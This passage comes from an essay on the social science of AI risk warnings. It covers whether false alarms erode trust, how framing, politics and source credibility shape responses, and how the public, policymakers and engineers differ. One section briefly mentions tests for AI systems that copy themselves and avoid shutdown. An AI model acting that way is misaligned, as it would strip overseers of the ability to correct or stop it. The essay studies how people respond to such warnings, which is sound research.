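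There is less evidence on behaviour for AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than a quarter of participants in Social Change Lab's AI trial signed a real petition for regulation. The figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which warning led people to sign, or how many would have signed without one. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the lab randomised only the warnings, so people who were already keen to regulate AI may have been both angrier and more likely to sign.

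The essay also compares two real-world events. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a London protest in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march, and the petitioners were trying to stop a single local project. They succeeded in stopping it.

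Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment they measured support for AI policies. Their article's main text reports only the effects on beliefs about AI's capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines change votes or signatures. They published their data, so anyone can check.

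Support for AI regulation may depend less on wording than concern about AI does. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that support for oversight persisted across several ways of asking about the same policies. Most questions paired a policy with the strongest objection to it, a harder test than asking whether people want AI to be safe. But the survey was too small to detect modest effects of wording. Its margin of error was 4.2 percentage points for the whole sample, so if each half had seen a different wording, a gap of up to about eight points between the halves could have been due to chance.

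A registered trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, plans 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. If about half of people initially support a policy, groups of that size can reliably detect only shifts of at least 12 or 13 percentage points, compared with the two-point effect on behaviour in the protest trial.

### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions in the same survey that presented the headlines, and excluded earlier participants from the later experiments, so they measured immediate reactions to a single exposure. A reader who rates AI as more dangerous a minute after seeing five alarming headlines may have forgotten them a week later. Other readers may see similar headlines every day and have already changed their minds, so five more would make little difference.

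A longer and more engaging exposure can have a much larger immediate effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject before the event changed their estimates more. The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk. Some may also have raised their estimates because they could tell what the organisers hoped to hear.

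Neither study followed people for months, but research on animal welfare has looked further ahead. *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy* (Polanco, 2026), a study for the research organisation Faunalytics, tested the short- and long-term effects of a single exposure to videos and articles about farmed animals. The material affected people emotionally but didn't shift their behaviour, and some of it backfired with usually sympathetic audiences. The result doesn't show that AI messages would fail in the same way, since changing your diet may be harder than signing a petition, but it is a reason not to treat an emotional reaction as a sign of later action.

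### Telling people that earlier warnings failed

None of these AI experiments compared people who had learned that earlier warnings proved false with people who had learned that earlier warnings came true. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of news, and Social Change Lab varied the kind of harm. Their results can help a campaigner choose a subject, but they don't show whether people adjust their response based on a source's track record.

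Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen. The opinion research firm recommended a story that began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the break-in and ended with future catastrophes. This message came close to using a track record, because the break-in works like a true alarm that makes the next warning more believable. But Engagious did not describe a randomised comparison with a version that left out the break-in, so the tests can't show how much it added.

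The closest experiments on AI concern advice and predictions. In one, Jones and colleagues measured the effect of a good record by comparing how often an adviser persuaded people on the first question, before it had any record, and on the last, after it had been helpful. The adviser happened to be right more often on the first question (63%) than on the last (49%). This difference would have made a good record look less useful than it was, so the researchers adjusted for whether the adviser was right. A test of AI warnings could avoid the problem by giving every group the same new warning.

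*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that an AI's influence on people's choices was still detectable after its predictions had repeatedly failed. The 1,305 participants played a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a predictor has already guessed what a person will choose, and the reward depends on the guess. Many gave up a guaranteed reward because they thought the AI might have foreseen their choice. The researchers deliberately did not tell participants how reliable the AI was.

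An effect can weaken and still be detectable, so this result doesn't rule out the cry-wolf effect, although it seems to contradict it. The participants were also reasoning about a machine that might know their own minds, which differs from deciding whether to believe a scientist's warning about machines in general.

Outside AI, the closest experiment on a discredited source is Rafkin and colleagues' 2020 study of Donald Trump's statements about the coronavirus, in which reminders of past errors lowered the government's credibility. Those errors were false reassurances, though, and people who were told a danger was small might discount a warning for a different reason than people who prepared for a disaster that never came. Major and Atwood studied an actual false alarm, a failed earthquake prediction, but they did not randomly assign exposure to it.

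The seasonal forecast game is the best rough guide to how large an effect failed AI warnings might have. In that game, nine seasons of frequent false alarms lowered offers for protection by a fifth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. However, most participants would only read about the failed AI warnings, while the forecast players experienced the false alarms themselves.

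Researchers could run the test without deceiving anyone. Some participants could read an accurate account of OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 presenting it as a false alarm, and others could read an equally accurate account presenting it as correct. Everyone would then read the same new warning.

### Whose credibility a failed warning damages

When an AI company gives a false alarm, people may trust only that company less, or they may trust everyone who warns about AI less. The second reaction would be more harmful, since careful researchers would lose credibility because of someone else's mistake. But it may be reasonable if the sources rely on the same evidence. If five groups repeat one laboratory's finding and it turns out to be wrong, people have reason to doubt all five.

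The survey after Hawaii's missile alert and Breznitz's shock experiments suggested that a false alarm does the most damage to trust in warnings about similar threats. If AI warnings work the same way, a failed prediction of extinction should reduce trust in later predictions of extinction, even those from different people, more than it reduces trust in other warnings, such as those about fraud.

People also distinguish between sources. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four experiments with about 55,000 Americans, run by researchers there and at Princeton. Participants learned which groups supported or opposed solutions to national problems, including AI policies. Joint support from scientists and ordinary citizens made people more likely to back a policy or donate money, even when government bodies and companies opposed it. Scientists might plausibly keep their influence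 after a company's false alarm, but the experiments didn't include a source whose earlier warning had failed. The donations also went to a data privacy charity, so they don't show that endorsements affect what people do about AI.

To test whether a failed AI warning discredits only the company that issued it or AI warnings in general, researchers could tell half of the participants that a company's earlier warning had failed and the other half that it had come true. Within each half, some would then read a new warning from the same company and others would read the same text from an unconnected university. If the failure discredits only the company, it should not affect how people respond to the university's warning. Detecting a gap of one-fifth of a standard deviation would take about 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total, which is fewer than Social Change Lab recruited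 for its AI trial.

### Political views and the people missing from the samples

Random assignment prevents political differences from biasing the comparison between groups, but liberals and conservatives may still respond differently to the same message, and an average would not show this. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology. In an evenly split sample, a rise of 0.56 points among liberals and none among conservatives would produce the same average rise of 0.28. Such a split is plausible because concern about extinction has risen among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives.

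Agreement on policy doesn't rule it out either. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences in its survey negligible, and Engagious thought its story worked with men and women of both ideologies. But one person can support a safety rule because they fear losing their job, and another can support the same rule because they fear losing control of AI. A failed prediction of extinction would give only the second person a reason to change their mind.

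Members of the public also don't decide whether to release a model or pass a law. Policymakers do, but they are hard to study with survey experiments because there are so few of them. Teneo surveyed 102 British MPs, which is a lot for a survey of politicians. If researchers split 102 MPs between two messages, a gap of up to about 19 percentage points could be due to chance.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) applied the method to AI experts, randomly assigning them one of four readings. Two were AI warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison group read a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, which separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of simply reading about AI. The fourth reading was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in which the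 programmer Bill Joy warned mainly about other technologies. Experts could judge how accurate Joy's warning had proved, but the experiment did not randomly tell some of them that it had failed and others that it had come true.

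## Whether the alarm experiments apply to audiences of AI safety research

None of the survey experiments on AI messages tested whether failed warnings weaken the response to new ones. Until somebody tests this, predictions about how people will respond to AI safety findings have to come from experiments with shocks, alarms and forecasts.

### A hypothesis that could turn out false

The hypothesis is that the fewer past AI warnings someone believes came true, the less attention they will pay to a new finding about an AI system's behaviour, or the less they will do about it.

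Both people have to read the same finding, because a careful reader should respond less to weak evidence whatever the source's track record. Their beliefs about that record also have to differ for a reason unrelated to their opinion of AI. People who already think the danger is exaggerated may remember failed warnings best, and then their doubts would explain their view of the record. Researchers could solve this problem by randomly giving people different accounts of past warnings, such as the two accounts of GPT-2 described earlier. The hypothesis would be false if, in an experiment large enough to detect a small difference, the accounts changed how many warnings people thought had come true but not how they responded to the new finding.

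Under probability matching, if an account lowers people's estimate of the track record from 60% to 40%, the share who respond should also fall by 20 percentage points. In the seasonal forecast game, the effect was only about 15% as large as the record alone would imply, which here would mean a drop of 3 points. An experiment with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point drop, but the same chance of detecting a 3-point drop would require about 4,400 in each group. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore be evidence against probability matching but not against the hypothesis.

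### Reasons to expect the same effect

In Breznitz's experiments, a single cancelled threat reduced fear of the next one, so even a few failed AI warnings might make people respond less to later ones.

Audiences of AI safety research may not need to experience failed warnings themselves to be influenced by them. In several experiments, people changed their behaviour after only reading how reliable an alarm or adviser was. A few examples can also be enough. In an experiment in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, participants saw five example predictions from each of several supposed psychics, who then predicted the result of the participant's own lottery. Participants changed their beliefs much more after a prediction from a psychic whose examples had been accurate.

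Experiments have also found the cry-wolf effect in measures of fear, button presses and payments. These measures have little in common, so the effect probably extends at least somewhat to attention to news and support for policies. But participants expected to find out within minutes whether they would get a shock or lose money, and people reading about AI rarely expect to learn the outcome that soon.

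Research on forecasters gives more qualified support. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes an experiment by Önkal and colleagues, who compared the effects of a forecaster's record and status. People gave more weight to advice from a forecaster with a good record, but they did not give less weight to advice from one with a poor record. Jones and colleagues found nearly the opposite with AI assistants, where feedback mostly reduced trust in bad ones. Both results make sense if a record matters mainly when it differs from what people expected. Jones's participants trusted the assistant from the start, while Önkal's may have expected little from an unfamiliar forecaster. If so, failed AI warnings should reduce trust most among people who used to trust the source.

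### Few warnings and slow feedback

Participants in the alarm experiments often heard about 100 alarms. Someone who follows the news casually may remember only three or four AI warnings, so their initial expectation should matter much more. Suppose a person initially expects half of all warnings to be true and gives that expectation as much weight as ten warnings. After 100 alarms, of which 25 were true, the person should expect 27% of future alarms to be true. After four warnings, of which one was true, the figure should be 43%. The same 25% record should therefore reduce responses to AI warnings much less than it reduces responses to laboratory alarms.

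The same reasoning could explain why people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now?* that apocalyptic forecasts have no history of success and that people can observe them only when they fail. A listener who judges extinction warnings only by this record will therefore trust them less every year, however great the danger is. According to Labroots (2021), the study examined 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe, the oldest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. Rode said that repeated failures could undermine public trust in the science. This is a reasonable concern, but the study analysed the forecasts and how widely they spread online, not public trust.

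Late feedback also makes any record harder to learn. In an experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learning to sort items into categories were right 82% of the time if they got immediate feedback and 74% of the time if they got it later. The real gap was probably wider, because the analysis left out people who never learned the task, 17 with deferred feedback and three with immediate feedback.

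*Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein draw between "kind" environments, where feedback is quick and clear, and "wicked" ones, where it is delayed, incomplete or misleading. People hear laboratory alarms in kind environments but warnings about future AI in wicked ones, and they may not adjust for the difference. *Too humble for words* argues that the public is at least as divided on questions where experts are very reliable as on other questions. If so, people will still judge AI warnings when feedback is slow, but their impression of the warnings' track record can drift from the facts, and an early false alarm could shape that impression for years.

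Forecasters can also have a good record on questions that have little bearing on the danger itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. Someone who ignores a scientist's record on next year's AI benchmarks when judging a warning about 2100 may therefore be reasoning well, even though the hypothesis predicts a response to that record.

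### Disagreement about which warnings were false

Everyone in a shock experiment can agree that no shock came, but people who made or believed an AI warning may refuse to count it as a failed forecast. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts defended failed forecasts by arguing that the predicted event had nearly happened. Experts with a strong need for simple, definite answers were especially likely to do this.

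The same event can therefore improve a source's record in one person's opinion and damage it in another's. If the two changes are about equal, the average response to the next warning will stay about the same, even though each person responded to the record as they counted it. An experimenter who looked only at the average would wrongly reject the hypothesis.

Some disagreements about AI risk have deeper causes than how people count past warnings. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

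The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, and the concerned group would worry less if no such abilities appeared. This supports the idea that people care whether warnings come true. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

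### Many sources and second-hand records

An operator with one alarm knows which device gave each false alarm, but AI warnings come from companies, universities, campaigners and former employees, and people find it hard to keep track of how accurate each one has been. In *Whom to trust?*, participants answered trivia questions and saw answers from sources that differed in accuracy. When they had to name the more credible source, 66% were right. If those who didn't know guessed at random, only about 32% had noticed the difference. In two later experiments, where participants could answer "neither", 40% and 39% picked the right source.

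A company's false alarm should therefore damage trust in that company less than a single device's false alarm would damage trust in the device, and a careful laboratory would get less credit for its good record.

Many people also hear AI warnings secondhand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were working with popular online creators. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a creator to make received 1.6 million. Most of that video's viewers probably had no opinion of ControlAI's track record, so their response is more likely to depend on whether they trust the creator, whose reputation may come from videos about physics or biology.

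The media also change how certain a warning sounds. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic climate forecasts had a smaller online presence when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people. If AI warnings spread in the same way, the public will mostly see the confident ones. A forecast of a 10% chance of disaster can easily reach people as a prediction of disaster, and they will count it as false if nothing happens.

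Repetition can make a claim more believable without any new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that general warnings hardly reduced it. Repeated statements gained 0.38 standard deviations in apparent truth when people learned just before the test that some statements might be false, and 0.37 when they didn't. Labels marking particular statements as true or false changed the effect.

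Repetition could therefore make people more likely to believe a warning even if past warnings were often wrong, or more likely to believe that AI researchers always cry wolf even if past warnings were usually right. People's responses could then change with the news coverage even if no warning had come true or failed.

### Political views and suspected motives

People misjudge a source's accuracy when they know its politics, even if the subject has nothing to do with politics. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), Americans classified coloured shapes and answered political questions. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four sources, which were presented as people but were really computer programs. Each source agreed with the participant on either 80% or 20% of the political questions and was right about either 80% or 50% of the shapes. Participants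 saw each source classify 20 shapes and learned every time whether it was right. The 97 participants who had correctly noticed which sources shared their politics then rated the sources and chose whose advice on shapes to see.

| Source's politics | Shapes it got right | Competence rating (0–100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| Similar | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| Different | 80% | 63 | 24% |
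| Different | 50% | 56 | 13% |

Participants preferred a politically similar source that was no better than chance to a politically different one that was right 80% of the time. On average, similar politics raised a source's share of choices by 13 percentage points, while high accuracy raised it by 7.

Credentials also matter less than shared opinions on a divisive subject. In one experiment in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 1,776 Americans read about a researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher's views affected trust more than twice as much as expertise did. Participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them more than a medical researcher with long experience who didn't. However, both pro-choice and pro-life participants still trusted a better-qualified researcher more, and in an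 earlier experiment that gave no information about opinions, relevant training and experience had the largest effects.

If AI warnings work the same way, political loyalty will matter more than the track record, though the record will still matter, and loyalty will also distort people's beliefs about that record. The distortion should be smaller than in the abortion experiment, at least for now. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported that concern about the speed of AI development crosses party lines and that few Americans think either party would handle AI better.

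If people suspect a company's motives, its track record might not affect how they respond to its warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the companies' warnings had raised the question of what they stood to gain. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three common answers: the companies want to make their products look powerful, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to ban their smaller competitors. Someone who believes any of these has no reason to change their mind when an earlier warning fails, because they never treated it as evidence.

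Alexander replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, so it only removes a reason to ignore the record.

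Even people who distrust a source may not ignore it completely. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants knew that one source gave false feedback half the time, which made its feedback worthless. They were still about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after that source told them it was good. A suspicious audience might therefore respond slightly to every warning, whatever the source's track record.

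### When the response is attention or policy support

Reading a summary of a safety test takes a minute, so under the threshold rule it is worthwhile even if very few such warnings come true. A poor record of past warnings should hardly reduce attention to new ones. Delaying a product for six months is worthwhile only if the danger is fairly likely, so a change in the record could easily change that decision. A study that counted only clicks on news stories might therefore miss a strong cry-wolf effect among people with harder decisions to make.

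Policy support is harder to predict. Telling a pollster that you support a law takes no effort and has almost no effect on whether the law passes, so respondents may simply be expressing what they value. How burdensome the policy is still seems to matter. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is roughly what we'd expect if people accept mild precautions at a lower probability of danger than drastic ones, though neither pollster asked people how many earlier warnings had come true.

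### Three readers and ten findings

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have read the same ten safety findings, each warning about a different kind of AI behaviour. They agree on what happened afterwards but not on what makes a warning true. Anna counts a warning as true only if the behaviour caused harm. Ben also counts it if the behaviour appeared outside the laboratory without doing much harm, and Clara also counts it if developers had to fix the problem.

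| What happened later | Findings | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour harmed someone | 2 | True | True | True |
| It appeared in ordinary use but did little harm | 3 | False | True | True |
| Developers changed the system and it stopped | 3 | False | False | True |
| Nobody saw it again | 2 | False | False | False |
| **Track record** | **10** | **20%** | **50%** | **80%** |

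Suppose the three readers read ten more findings, all equally convincing, and have no other way to judge them. The next table shows how many findings they would respond to if they matched probabilities, and how many if they used a threshold. The thresholds are invented and are the same for all three readers.

| Rule and response | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, for any response | 2 | 5 | 8 |
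| Threshold of 5%, reading a summary | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold of 40%, writing to a politician | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold of 70%, delaying a product | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If readers match their response rate to the reliability of the warnings, the type of response makes no difference. If they use a threshold, Anna reads everything but does nothing else, so a researcher who measured only attention would think she trusted the findings as much as Clara did.

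The two rules also lead to different responses after more false warnings. Suppose three more warnings prove false by everyone's standards. Anna's record falls from 20% to 15%, Ben's from 50% to 38% and Clara's from 80% to 62%. With matching, all three respond a little less often. With a threshold of 40%, Ben keeps writing to politicians after the first two false warnings but stops after the third, when his record drops below 40%. Anna had already stopped, and Clara continues.

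Researchers also can't substitute their own count of successful warnings for their readers' counts. In the example, a researcher who used Ben's definition would conclude that Anna responded too little and Clara too much, even if both followed their own counts exactly.

Real findings are not equally convincing, so an experiment would have to use findings of similar strength, or ask readers how convincing they found each one. Otherwise, readers who were judging the evidence carefully could appear to be matching.

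### The public, policymakers and AI engineers

The public seldom learns what happened after a finding, can't rerun the test, and can usually do little about it. Most people probably have only a vague impression of the record of past warnings, so politics and trust in the presenter should influence them more than any count of those warnings. That impression doesn't seem to have been very negative in 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

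Policymakers can question witnesses and ask government scientists to check a finding. But their mistakes can also do more harm, because a law can damage an industry and a failure to act can end in disaster. They should therefore want stronger evidence before passing a law than a member of the public needs to support it in a poll.

Reactions to AI safety warnings diverged quickly in the US Congress. On 11 September 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency" after the warnings from Anthropic insiders. Three days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that lawmakers still disagreed about what to do. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) then described Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab and distrusted the largest AI companies more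 than they distrusted the technology. By late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability.

Suspicion of the companies and irritation with their leaders explain this better than a cry-wolf effect does, because a warning about human extinction can't prove false in six weeks. The articles also quote different politicians, so they don't show that anyone who was alarmed in September had stopped worrying by October.

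AI engineers get the fastest feedback because they can often run a published test on their own system the same day. They are in a similar position to the students Manzey tested, who rarely ignored alarms they could check. Engineers with time to check will probably rely less than the public on how accurate past warnings were. They may stop checking when a deadline approaches, as some of the students did when given a third task.

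*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more pessimistic prediction. It argues that AI researchers have already seen early warning signs in systems too weak to hurt anyone, and that this has inoculated them against concern. This would differ from the cry-wolf effect because the signs it describes were real. Researchers would have got used to true alarms about small dangers, so more reliable alarms would not make them respond more. The argument is plausible, but the piece offers no experiment comparing engineers who saw the early signs with engineers who didn't.

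Competition may also stop engineers' employers from acting on a warning they believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is a mathematical analysis of two companies that each have private evidence about a danger and must decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to share their evidence. In the model, both companies wait for a very high level of risk before acting because they fear losing the race, so even a convincing warning may not lead to joint action. A company that shares only its most alarming evidence can also make its rival suspect a trick. Sharing the tests that found nothing could reduce that suspicion. It would also give engineers a count of correct rejections, which they currently lack and need to calculate a false alarm rate.
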